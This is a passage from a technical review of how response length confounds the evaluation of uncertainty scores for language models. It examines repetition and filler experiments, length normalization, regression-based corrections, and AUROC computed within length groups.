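The more serious objection to relying on length is that its link to errors can change without warning. *The Illusion of Progress* found that adding example answers to the prompt raised the AUROC of length on TriviaQA from 0.673 to 0.729 for Mistral but lowered it from 0.691 to 0.640 for Llama. In Althoubi's tests, the AUROC of length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 when he moved from MATH-500 to four other benchmarks, and length was the only one of the four signals he compared that got worse for all eight models. Training could also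 change the link, because a developer who penalizes long traces to save computation would change their length without necessarily changing how often the model is wrong.

Fixed length cut-offs are especially unreliable. Wang and Li found that a cut-off of 745 characters best separated wrong from error-free answers in their pooled data. Answers about a named finding averaged 299 characters, so this cut-off would classify most of them as error-free, although the models got between a fifth and two thirds of them wrong.

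## Experiments that change answer length on purpose

Long answers may belong to harder questions, contain more claims or come from a model that does not know the answer, so an observed correlation with length also reflects these differences. An experiment can isolate the effect of length by lengthening an answer without changing its content. The answer is then exactly as true as before, so any change in its uncertainty score or correctness label must come from the added text.

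Researchers vary answer length by either editing a finished answer or changing the prompt. Editing keeps the content fixed but produces text that a model would rarely write. Changing the prompt produces natural text, but the model may give a different answer.

### Repeating the sentences of an answer

*The Illusion of Progress* describes an experiment in which the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers up to four times. The facts in the answers stayed the same, but AUROC rose with every repetition.

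| Repetitions | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.909 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.948 | 0.919 |

The researchers conclude that simple repetition can manipulate ROUGE, but they don't name the uncertainty score behind these AUROCs or say which labels they used after lengthening the answers. The first row offers some evidence that the score is perplexity. Without example answers in the prompt, Mistral's perplexity has an AUROC of 0.852 on NQ-Open and 0.843 on TriviaQA under ROUGE. But its AUROC on SQuAD is 0.516, and none of the nine scores in the paper's main results has an AUROC of 0.842 on that dataset.

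If the score is perplexity, the 0.852 is probably 0.148 with the score's direction reversed, as the relabelling results suggested. In perplexity's normal direction, repetition would then have made the score worse, lowering its AUROC from 0.148 to 0.036.

Whether the researchers recomputed the labels matters even more. If they did so using ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3, a correct answer that contains the reference passes only if it has at most about 5.7 times as many words as the reference. Repeating the whole answer multiplies its length without adding to the overlap, so the original answer must be shorter to pass.

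| Repetitions | Longest correct answer that still passes, for a two-word reference | Threshold with the same effect on the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 words | 0.30 |
| 1 | 5 words | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3 words | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2 words | 0.94 |

After four repetitions, only answers about as short as the reference would still count as right. Longer correct answers would be labelled wrong, which raises the AUROC of any score that increases with length, even if the score stays the same. The first repetition lowers the length limit most, from 11 words to 5, and also brings the largest rise in AUROC on all three question sets. Recomputed labels would also leave few right answers to compare. Even before any repetition, ROUGE marked only about 280 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers and 240 of its SQuAD answers right.

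If the researchers instead kept the original labels, the rise must come from the uncertainty score reordering the answers. A word count could not produce it, because doubling every answer's length does not change the order of the answers. The result would then not be evidence of how ROUGE treats repetition.

The experiment therefore shows that AUROC can rise even when the facts in the answers stay the same. It does not show which uncertainty score's AUROC rose, whether the rise came from changes in the score or in the labels, or whether repetition would change the ranking of methods. Changing the score and the labels separately would identify the source of the rise. Judge labels would be a useful control, since an accurate judge should give a repeated answer the same label as the original, but the paper reports no AUROCs based on judge labels for the repeated answers.

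### Repeated text is easier to predict

Repetition is also an unusual way to lengthen an answer, because it changes the token probabilities that many scores depend on. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) measured how likely a model is to produce a sentence that already appears in its context. Ten repetitions raised the probability substantially in every model tested, including models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found a similar effect in two models that listen and speak at the same time. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not occurred, the more often the models repeated it.

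For example, a three-token answer with one doubtful token at probability 0.4 and two easy ones at 0.95 has a summed negative log-probability of 1.02 and a perplexity of 1.40. If the answer is repeated four more times and the model gives every token in the later copies a probability of 0.98, the sum rises only to 1.26 and the perplexity falls to 1.09. A natural answer of the same length might instead state five separate facts, each with the same token probabilities as the original answer. Its sum would be 5.09 and its perplexity would still be 1.40. A score's response to repetition is therefore a poor guide to its response to long answers that contain new claims.

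The effect also varies between answers. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repetition raises a sentence's probability more when its initial probability is higher. Repeating every answer the same number of times could therefore change the answers' ranking by uncertainty score, even if their labels stay fixed.

### Adding example answers to the prompt

*The Illusion of Progress* also compares prompts with and without five example answers. Both prompts ask the model to answer as briefly as possible, and the examples show how brief that should be.

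On TriviaQA, the examples raise Mistral's accuracy from 29.0 to 53.8 percent under ROUGE, but only from 64.8 to 69.7 percent under the judge. If the judge is roughly right, about 20 of the 25 points gained under ROUGE come from the form of the answers. On SQuAD, accuracy rises from 5.8 to 16.0 percent under ROUGE but falls from 25.3 to 22.6 percent under the judge.

The examples also bring the two sets of AUROCs closer together. The table gives Mistral's average AUROCs over the three question sets. The gap is the ROUGE AUROC minus the judge AUROC.

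| Score | No examples: ROUGE | Judge | Gap | Five examples: ROUGE | Judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.264 | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.172 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.167 | 0.777 | 0.635 | 0.142 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.161 | 0.760 | 0.694 | 0.066 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.830 | 0.697 | 0.133 |
| LogDet | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.134 | 0.679 | 0.641 | 0.038 |
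| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.070 | 0.750 | 0.732 | 0.018 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.046 | 0.754 | 0.659 | 0.095 |

The gap narrows for every score except length-normalized entropy. For Llama, it narrows for every score except semantic entropy, which does slightly better under the judge with either prompt. Llama's gap for eRank falls from 0.127 to 0.029.

Mistral's results differ between question sets, which its averages don't show. Perplexity's gap falls from 0.268 to 0.172 on NQ-Open and from 0.216 to 0.107 on TriviaQA, but grows from 0.016 to 0.146 on SQuAD. Without examples, perplexity was close to chance on SQuAD under both kinds of label, so there was almost no gap to reduce. The same happens with eRank.

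Length remains a confounder even when answers are shorter. With examples in the prompt, length still has the highest AUROC for Mistral when ROUGE labels the answers. Perplexity, Eigenscore and eRank all outperform semantic entropy with ROUGE labels but do worse than it with the judge's labels.

The narrower gap is consistent with a length penalty, but the comparison cannot isolate length, because examples in the prompt change the content of the answers as well as their length. Llama's refusals on NQ-Open rose from 139 to 692 when the prompt included examples. The increase equals 15 percent of the questions, and Llama's accuracy under the judge fell by about as much, from 43.2 to 29.2 percent. All seven uncertainty scores in the table also do better under the judge with examples, so part of the narrowing comes from that improvement and not from a smaller ROUGE advantage.

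### Asking for longer answers

Another experiment in *The Illusion of Progress* kept the same examples and changed only the instruction about length. The accuracy under the first instruction equals Mistral's judge accuracy on TriviaQA, so the experiment probably used that model and question set. The paper gives no unit for the lengths.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean length of right answers | Mean length of wrong answers |
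|---|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 69.7% | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| In few words | 69.8% | 28.7 | 60.3 |
| None about length | 63.4% | 104.2 | 140.7 |
| Detailed and comprehensive | 60.4% | 196.9 | 197.1 |

Wrong answers are on average about twice as long as right ones when the prompt asks for brevity. The difference disappears when the prompt asks for detail, and the quartiles of the two groups' lengths are also nearly identical. Length would then be almost useless as an uncertainty score, although the model still gets about 40 percent of the questions wrong. This suggests that length helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model can stop early and does so more often on questions it can answer correctly.

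A limit on output length may have contributed. Half of the detailed answers have lengths between about 181 and 213, a narrow range for free text, which suggests that generation often stopped at a fixed number of tokens. If so, some answers may have ended before giving the requested fact, which would also lower accuracy.

The researchers take the fall in accuracy as evidence that length helps cause errors. In an appendix they argue the opposite, that length results from the model's reasoning and does not directly cause errors, since step-by-step reasoning lengthens answers and often makes them more accurate. The appendix is closer to what the experiment supports. Asking for detail invites new claims, so the content changes along with the length, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of extra length from that of extra opportunities for error.

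The same paper offers better evidence that the question can affect both length and accuracy. The researchers had a language model rewrite 1,000 TriviaQA questions to be vaguer while keeping the same answers. Mistral's accuracy fell from 66.4 to 56.4 percent, and the mean length of its right answers rose from 29.0 to 48.4. In a separate test, they put a misleading paragraph before each question, which made answers somewhat longer but hardly changed accuracy, at 67.1 percent.

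Asking for more detail can also raise quality scores. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default or detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios. Between the concise and detailed prompts, the median response grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen. Checklist scores rose with length in both models, because a longer response has more chances to meet each criterion. A tester who turned those scores into labels with a fixed threshold would tend to mark short responses wrong. ROUGE-L F1 has the opposite bias on short factual questions. The higher checklist scores may be partly deserved, since detailed responses can contain more correct clinical reasoning.

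### Filler in the reasoning

Braun and colleagues kept the question and the answer fixed and lengthened only the reasoning between them. They asked Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers with no reasoning. They then inserted a counting sequence ("1, 2, 3" and so on) into the space for reasoning, at 100 different lengths of up to 20,000 tokens. At each length, they checked that the original answer was still the model's most likely continuation.

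| Score | What it uses | Effect of more filler |
|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-probability | Sum over tokens | Rises |
| TokUR, the model's sensitivity to small random changes in its weights | Sum over tokens | Rises |
| Mean negative log-probability, mean token entropy, Self-Certainty, DeepConf | Average over tokens | Moves towards the filler's value |
| Maximum softmax probability | First token only | Stays nearly constant |
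| Cone alignment, the strength of doubt-related directions in the hidden state | State at the end of the reasoning | Shifts modestly, then levels off |

Most of the effect of changing answer length follows from the arithmetic of sums and averages. For example, if the answer is one token with a negative log-probability of 0.7 and each filler token adds 0.01, then 1,000 filler tokens raise the sum from 0.7 to 10.7 and lower the average from 0.7 to about 0.01.

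This is the cleanest of the length experiments because it uses no correctness labels and the answer cannot change, but it does not measure how much the effects matter for finding errors. Braun and colleagues summarize each effect as a rank correlation with the amount of filler and standardize the curves within each question, so the results show the direction and shape of each effect but not its size relative to the difference between right and wrong answers. They also report no AUROC. Adding the same amount of filler to every answer could change a score greatly and still leave the answers ranked in the same order, which would leave AUROC unchanged.

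The experiment is also limited in which scores it tests. It leaves out semantic entropy, which requires sampling new answers, because the answer must stay fixed. Braun and colleagues' own score, the U-Lens, multiplies cone alignment by the mean token entropy of the reasoning. The experiment tests both factors but not their product. Filler dilutes the entropy, so it should dilute the U-Lens as well.

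Counting is also far more predictable than real reasoning, where longer text usually brings new steps and doubts. So an average should lose less of its signal in a real trace than it does with counting. A sum keeps growing in both cases, and TokUR does lose much more of its signal than mean token entropy when Braun and colleagues compare real traces of similar length.

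## Removing length from the score by averaging or regression

When an uncertainty score rises with response length, the simplest remedy is to divide the score by the number of tokens. A more flexible remedy is to fit the score's trend with length on a sample of answers and subtract it from the score. Both remedies change the score but not the correctness labels.

### What division assumes

Dividing an uncertainty score by response length removes the length trend completely only if the score is proportional to length. This condition fails when an answer has one uncertain token and the rest are predictable. Adding more predictable tokens raises the summed uncertainty but lowers the average, so longer answers look more uncertain before division and less uncertain after it.

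Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), interpret dividing by length as assuming that a model's expected uncertainty does not depend on the length of its answer. They consider this roughly true in some cases, but found the advantage of dividing less clear-cut where it isn't. The survey *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (2023) raises the related objection that long texts may really be harder to get right, which division ignores.

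### Whether the undivided sum does better

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024), Aichberger and colleagues propose a score that needs very little compute. The model writes one answer by always taking the most likely next token, and the score is that answer's total negative log-probability. The score worked best when it wasn't divided by answer length, even on tasks where lengths varied a lot. They attribute this to dilution, since averaging over many easy tokens reduces the effect of the few unlikely ones.

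There is also a theoretical reason to keep the sum. It approximates the probability of the model's most likely answer, which Ielanskyi and colleagues describe as a justified measure of uncertainty. A per-token average isn't the probability of any answer. However, the sum covers only one exact wording, and a long answer can usually be reworded in more ways without changing its meaning.

Dilution could explain why the sum does better, but so could labels that penalize length. Aichberger and colleagues tested both whole sentences and short phrases, and a word-overlap label with a fixed threshold would mark many correct sentences as wrong. In the relabelling results of Santilli and colleagues, negative sequence probability did much better than perplexity under ROUGE-L F1 but slightly worse under the LLM judge.

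Dividing by length does not always do better with judge labels, though. In the question-answering tests of Ielanskyi and colleagues, the sum reached the top three about three times as often as perplexity, so an overlap formula can't fully explain the sum's lead. But for semantic entropy, the length-normalized version did better than the plain one. Answer length alone also did well in these tests, so part of the sum's lead may come from wrong answers really being longer.

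### Subtracting a fitted line

UNCERTAINTY-LINE, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, estimates the length trend from data. It starts from a sample of answers to the same kind of task, with the length and uncertainty score of each, and fits a straight line:

predicted score = a × length + b.

The method subtracts a new answer's predicted score from its actual score. The difference, called the residual, is positive when the answer is more uncertain than usual for its length. This step needs no correctness labels.

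If quality really does vary with length, the residual throws away useful evidence. For such tasks the method fits a second line, on answers whose quality is known, and subtracts that prediction too:

corrected score = score − predicted score − predicted quality.

Subtracting the predicted quality raises the uncertainty score at lengths where answers tend to be bad.

Suppose the fitted lines are 0.15 × length + 0.5 for the score and 0.9 − 0.01 × length for quality. The table shows the calculation for two answers.

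| | 10-token answer | 40-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Predicted score | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Residual | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Predicted quality | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Corrected score | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Corrected score if all raw scores are first divided by 10 | −0.75 | −0.65 |

The raw score ranks the long answer as more uncertain, but the residual reverses the order because 5.0 is low for 40 tokens. The quality trend reduces the difference but does not eliminate it.

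The last row shows a weakness of the method, which is that its result depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 10 leaves the raw ranking and the residual ranking unchanged, but it shrinks the residuals relative to the quality trend, so the long answer becomes the more uncertain one again. The method therefore needs a rule for putting score and quality on one scale, and Vashurin and colleagues do not state one. Their plots show lengths, scores and quality on scales from about 0 to 1, which suggests that they rescaled each by its smallest and largest values. If so, a single answer with an extreme score could compress the other scores into a narrow range and give the quality trend more weight.

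A regression that predicts correctness from both the score and the length would avoid this problem, because it would estimate the weight of each. It would need labels, but so does the quality trend. Vashurin and colleagues got almost the same results from about 500 labelled outputs, spread evenly over the range of lengths, as from their full sample.

Subtracting a fitted line also corrects only the average score at each length, not the spread. If the token terms vary independently, the spread of their sum grows with the square root of length, so the residuals of 40-token answers are twice as spread out as those of 10-token answers. With equal numbers of both and normally distributed residuals, about 86 percent of the most uncertain tenth would be 40-token answers. If the score averages the token terms instead, the spread shrinks with length, and short answers make up most of the extremes.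 Second- and third-degree curves did not consistently improve on the line, and they also leave the spread uncorrected.

### How the scores depended on length

Vashurin and colleagues tested the method with three models released in 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B. The tasks were translation into English (eight datasets from the WMT translation competitions of 2014 and 2019), one-sentence news summaries (XSum) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They tested EuroLLM only on translation. The preprint covers six scores, and the published version adds TokenSAR, an average that gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning.

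The table gives the slopes of the raw scores against length, with length scaled from 0 to 1. The ranges are across models and, for translation, also across datasets.

| Score | Translation | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sequence log-probability | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| Sequence entropy from samples | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| The same, length-normalized | −0.17 to 0.02 | −0.04 to −0.03 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
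| Perplexity | −0.17 to 0.00 | −0.30 to −0.26 | −0.11 to −0.10 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.24 to −0.06 | −0.32 to −0.28 | −0.10 to −0.09 |
| TokenSAR | −0.18 to −0.03 | −0.31 to −0.26 | −0.11 to −0.10 |
| Dissimilarity of samples (ROUGE-L) | −0.17 to 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.22 to 0.28 |

Dividing by length reversed the length trend in scores based on a single answer, and on XSum the reversed trend was stronger than the original. The slopes also differ so much between tasks that a regression line fitted to translations would give the wrong correction for summaries.

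Even within a task, the correction can leave part of the trend. On one set of German–English translations by Llama, it reduced the slope of sequence log-probability from 0.45 to zero, but that of perplexity only from −0.14 to −0.06 and that of mean token entropy only from −0.18 to −0.07. The amounts removed exactly equal the slopes that the paper's appendix lists for this dataset, −0.08 for perplexity and −0.11 for mean token entropy. The remaining trend is therefore consistent with using a line fitted on another sample.

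### How much the correction helped

The correction raised the average PRR on translation by 0.09 for sequence log-probability, 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean token entropy, but did not raise it for sample dissimilarity. Translation quality was measured with COMET, a learned model that scores translations. About a third of the gain for sequence log-probability comes from the Finnish–English dataset, where Llama's PRR rose from 0.19 to 0.47.

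Averaging the published PRRs over the three models and eight translation datasets shows how the correction changes how the scores compare. MetricX is another learned quality measure.

| Score | COMET: raw | Corrected | MetricX: raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sequence log-probability | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
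| Dissimilarity of samples | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under MetricX, perplexity leads sequence log-probability by 0.21 before the correction and by 0.05 after it. Under COMET, the lead shrinks from about 0.07 to 0.03. Most of perplexity's apparent advantage in translation therefore came from how averaging handles length. Sample dissimilarity, which requires several extra translations, beats raw sequence log-probability under both measures but loses to the corrected version, which requires only one translation and a fitted line.

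On XSum, no score gained more than 0.03. On GSM8K, perplexity gained 0.09 and mean token entropy gained 0.08, but sequence log-probability gained nothing. The results on both tasks are from the version with a quality trend, which makes the GSM8K gains harder to interpret.

Llama's accuracy on GSM8K falls as answers get longer, with a slope of −0.28. The correction replaces each score's own length trend with the opposite of the accuracy trend, so every corrected score has a slope of about 0.28. Perplexity fell with length before the correction and rises with it afterward, and its PRR goes from 0.30 to 0.38. Sequence entropy from samples already had a slope of 0.27, and its PRR stays at 0.35. Much of the gain may therefore come from adding length as a predictor of errors. The procedure would produce a length-only baseline if it started from a score that was the same for every answer. The paper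 reports no such baseline, so it is unclear how close length alone would come to a PRR of 0.38.

### Do translation quality measures ignore length?

For translation, Vashurin and colleagues left out the quality trend because, they argue, quality measures barely depend on length. They write that most of the trends are not statistically significant, but their appendix lists 72 slopes, for three measures, three models and eight datasets, and 47 of them have a p-value below 0.05. The count is 45 in the preprint, which used a smaller version of MetricX for this check.

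Most of these trends are small. In the published version, 58 of the 72 slopes are below 0.10 in absolute value, and with a sample of 2,000 translations, even a weak trend can be statistically significant. But the slopes of perplexity are also small. On the 2019 German–English data, the slope is −0.05 for Llama's perplexity and −0.18 for COMET, so the trend in quality that the correction does not account for is more than three times as steep as the trend it removes.

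The direction of the trend with length also differs between measures. COMET scores fall with length in 23 of 24 cases, but scores from XCOMET, a related measure, rise with length on the 2019 Finnish, Lithuanian and Russian datasets for all three models. Since both measures score the same translations, at least one of them must depend on length for reasons other than quality.

Even weak trends in quality with length may still affect how good a score looks. Across the eight datasets, the PRR of sequence log-probability under COMET tends to be higher where COMET falls more steeply with length. The rank correlation, calculated from the published tables, is 0.83 for Llama, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.64 for EuroLLM. Shared length bias would produce this pattern, but so would datasets in which long sentences really are harder to translate. For Llama, the correlation is only about 0.5 under MetricX and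 0.2 under XCOMET, and eight datasets is a small sample.

*Penalizing Length* separates length from quality more directly by using professional translations from English into ten languages, which the researchers treat as free of errors. They made texts of one to five consecutive segments from the same document. All six quality measures gave lower scores to five segments than to one in every language. On a 100-point scale, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 for MetricX-24, 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi (a version of COMET) and 5.4 to 13.5 for a prompted Qwen3 8B. One minor error lowers a score by 4 points on this scale, so overlooked mistakes in the added text could explain part of the smaller drops but are unlikely to explain a drop of 13.5.

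A second experiment kept the source text fixed and compared 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators judged equally good. An unbiased measure would rate the shorter translation better half the time. MetricX-24 did so in 56.4 percent of pairs translated from English and 51.9 percent of pairs translated into English. The corresponding figures for CometKiwi were 50.4 and 60.4 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, favored longer translations, rating the shorter one better in 40.6 and 42.2 percent of pairs. Replacing a learned measure with an LLM judge may therefore reverse a length bias without removing it.

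These results do not apply directly to the tests of UNCERTAINTY-LINE. The measures in *Penalizing Length* use only the source and the translation, whereas Vashurin and colleagues also supplied a reference translation. With a reference, MetricX still penalized longer passages, but less. In the UNCERTAINTY-LINE data, MetricX rises slightly with length in 17 of 24 cases, perhaps because those tests used much shorter texts. The premise that quality does not depend on length seems reasonable for MetricX on most of these datasets, but weaker for COMET.

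The preprint's main results table also has a copying error that gives XCOMET the same numbers as MetricX. The published version has separate XCOMET results. For Llama on Czech–English, for example, the best PRR rises from 0.40 to 0.48, rather than from 0.47 to 0.54 as in the preprint's table. The error doesn't affect the average gains, because the preprint's appendix already had the right values. In the published table, the best corrected score beats the best raw score in 60 of 72 comparisons.

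### When the labels themselves penalize length

A trend in quality is only as reliable as the labels used to estimate it. GSM8K labels are fairly safe because a program can compare the final number with the reference answer. ROUGE-L F1 would be a bad choice for labeling answers to short factual questions.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the labeller accepts 50 percent of the short answers but only 10 percent of the long ones, so a quality trend fitted to its labels falls by 0.4 from short to long answers. The correction then adds 0.4 to the uncertainty score of every long answer, although long answers are right as often as short ones.

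A tester who fits the correction and evaluates it on the same kind of faulty label can report a large improvement from a change that made the score worse. The useful score from that example has no relation to length. If it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 among right answers and among wrong ones, the added 0.4 lowers its true AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72 but raises its measured AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84.

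Leaving out the quality trend prevents this, since the first regression uses no labels. But it corrects only the score, so the test is still confounded by length. The useful score has no length trend to remove, so its measured AUROC does not change, and a plain word count still beats it. Correcting the word count would reduce it to chance, but some methods in a benchmark may be left uncorrected. A corrected score that used to track length can then lose to them, because it no longer gets the undeserved boost to AUROC that they still get from length.

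## Comparing methods among answers of similar length

A tester can also leave the scores unchanged and compare only answers of similar length. Then no method gains by ranking long answers above short ones, whether or not its inventors corrected it for length.

### Ways to hold length fixed

Testers usually sort the answers by length and split them into groups, for instance ten of equal size. They compute AUROC within each group and average the results into a length-controlled AUROC, so short answers are no longer compared with long ones. Braun and colleagues, who use ten groups, cite two earlier versions of this method. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, found systematic length differences between correct and incorrect responses and built a length-neutral benchmark. Li, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *The Confidence Paradox*, recomputed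 their results within groups defined by word count.

To build a matched sample, the tester keeps equal numbers of answers labelled right and labelled wrong in each length group and discards the rest before computing anything. Length then no longer predicts the label, so a single AUROC over the whole sample is enough. But this AUROC still compares short answers with long ones. A score that rises with length can do worse on it than within length groups, because length now only adds noise to the score.

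Partial correlation needs no groups. The tester fits one straight line that predicts the score from length and another that predicts the label from length, then correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. With s for the score, w for the label "wrong" and l for length, the result is

(r_sw − r_sl × r_wl) ÷ √((1 − r_sl²) × (1 − r_wl²)),

where each r is an ordinary correlation. This removes only straight-line trends, so a score that rises steeply among short answers and then levels off keeps part of its length effect.

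In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) use the model's confidence at the first content-carrying token of an answer as their score. They correlate this score with answer length while holding correctness fixed, which does not measure how well the score finds errors at a given length. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the raw correlation between confidence and length was between −0.11 and −0.25. With correctness held fixed, it shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but stayed at −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral on TriviaQA. Adding or averaging over tokens cannot explain the remaining correlation, because the score uses only one token. Some questions may lead to both lower confidence and longer answers.

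A regression can also account for length. The tester fits a model that predicts errors from length alone, adds the uncertainty score, and reports how much AUROC rises. The tester should measure this gain on held-out questions, because even a random score slightly improves the fit on the questions used for fitting.

### How the weights change the result

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, half are short and half are long, and the labeller rejects 80 percent of the correct long ones. All answers within each group have the same length, so length has an AUROC of 0.50 there. The useful score has an AUROC of 0.80 among the short answers, whose labels are all correct. Its AUROC is 0.67 among the long answers, because 200 of the 450 labelled incorrect are actually correct. The combined AUROC depends on how the two groups are weighted.

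| Comparison | Weight of short answers | Weight of long answers | AUROC of length | AUROC of useful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers together | – | – | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Groups weighted by answers labelled wrong | 36% | 64% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Groups weighted equally | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Groups weighted by pairs | 74% | 26% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Matched sample | 83% | 17% | 0.50 | 0.78 |

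Weighting by answers labelled wrong matches an established method in medical statistics. A ROC curve plots the share of wrong answers that a score flags against the share of right answers it flags, at every cut-off, and AUROC is the area under this curve. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2009) develops a covariate-adjusted ROC curve for diagnostic tests whose values also depend on something else, such as a patient's age. The method ranks each patient with the disease among healthy patients of the same age, and the curve summarizes these ranks. For language models, the same procedure would rank each answer labelled wrong among the answers of the same length labelled right. Every answer labelled wrong counts once, so a length group's weight is its share of those answers.

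With these weights, the useful score gets 0.71, the same as over all answers. The score is unrelated to length, and all the answers labelled right are right, so ranking a wrong answer among right answers of its own length gives the same result on average as ranking it among all the right answers. The other weights raise the figure, although the score itself is unchanged, because they give more influence to the short answers, where the labels are better. Testers of language models usually weight groups by size, which here means equal weights.

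All four length-controlled comparisons correctly rank the useful score above the word count, but none recovers the useful score's true AUROC of 0.80, because 200 right answers are still labelled "wrong". The faulty labels distort the gain over length even more. With the true labels, adding the useful score to length raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.80. With the faulty labels, it raises AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.84 if the scores are normally distributed. The gain shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.10 because length already predicts the labeller's mistakes.

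Summing and averaging token scores also give the same ranking when answers have exactly the same number of tokens, because averaging divides every sum by the same number. Sequence log-probability and perplexity therefore have the same AUROC among such answers.

### Which scores lose most

Braun and colleagues tested the reasoning models Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) and Magistral 1.1 on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They formed the ten length groups separately for each model, benchmark and repetition. Besides the scores from their filler experiment, they included SentenceSAR, which adjusts an answer's probability by its similarity to other samples; Feature-Gaps, which is fitted to the model's hidden states using labelled answers; and P(True), which prompts the model to assess whether its own answer is true.

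In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) study multi-agent systems, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Their score, also called UMAS, averages the negative sequence log-probability over every answer in the exchange, adjusting each answer's contribution according to how confident the other agents were. They compare it with a plain average over the exchange and with scores computed from the final answer only, including CoCoA*, which combines the answer's probability with agreement among samples. Their length check covers 20 settings (two models, two ways of organizing the agents and five question sets), with about 200 questions in each. They group the answers into length quartiles.

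The table lists both sets of results as AUROCs, with the changes computed before rounding. The value for cone alignment is the average of the published figures for the three models.

| Study | Score | All answers | Similar length | Change | Gain over length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Answer length | 0.686 | 0.524 | −0.162 | – |
| | TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 | −0.094 | – |
| | SentenceSAR | 0.637 | 0.579 | −0.059 | – |
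| | Feature-Gaps | 0.688 | 0.633 | −0.055 | – |
| | Maximum token entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 | −0.050 | – |
| | Self-Certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 | −0.044 | – |
| | Cone alignment | 0.710 | 0.669 | −0.042 | – |
| | DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.661 | −0.018 | – |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 | −0.018 | – |
| | U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 | −0.018 | – |
| | Mean negative log-probability | 0.669 | 0.653 | −0.016 | – |
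| | Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 | −0.015 | – |
| | P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 | −0.011 | – |
| | Maximum softmax probability | 0.533 | 0.525 | −0.008 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Answer length | 0.663 | 0.560 | −0.102 | – |
| | UMAS | 0.745 | 0.693 | −0.052 | 0.056 |
| | Plain average over the exchange | 0.709 | 0.669 | −0.040 | 0.044 |
| | CoCoA* | 0.625 | 0.587 | −0.038 | 0.020 |
| | Negative sequence log-probability | 0.621 | 0.584 | −0.037 | 0.018 |
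| | Predictive entropy | 0.617 | 0.611 | −0.006 | 0.041 |
| | Perplexity | 0.560 | 0.579 | +0.020 | 0.019 |

In the reasoning-model test, the size of the fall largely follows how a score combines tokens. TokUR, which sums a term for every token, loses the most after length itself. Maximum token entropy uses only the most uncertain position, and it tends to rise with length because a longer trace has more positions to choose from. Most of the averages lose less than 0.02, and the maximum softmax probability, which uses only the first token, loses the least.

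This pattern may also explain why two results for DeepConf differ. Mallappa found that DeepConf fell to about chance after a correction for length, whereas here it loses 0.018. Mallappa tested the version that uses the lowest-confidence window in a solution, while Braun and colleagues used the version that averages confidence over all tokens.

Self-Certainty is also an average, but it drops by 0.044. Most of that drop comes from Gemma 4, where Self-Certainty falls from 0.678 to 0.561, while DeepConf falls only from 0.703 to 0.656. Both methods average over the same traces, so averaging alone does not explain such a large difference.

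TokUR has the third-highest AUROC over all answers but only the tenth-highest among answers of similar length. It needs five extra passes through the model, so a tester who looked only at the AUROC over all answers might use the extra computation to get information that a token count largely provides. Semantic entropy, which needs ten sampled answers, has only a slightly lower AUROC among answers of similar length, but it barely outperforms mean token entropy (0.660 compared with 0.659). Counting words of doubt in the reasoning also does poorly, with average AUROC falling from 0.60 to 0.55, in line with Althoubi's finding that such counts mostly track length.

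### How far the lead of U-Lens goes

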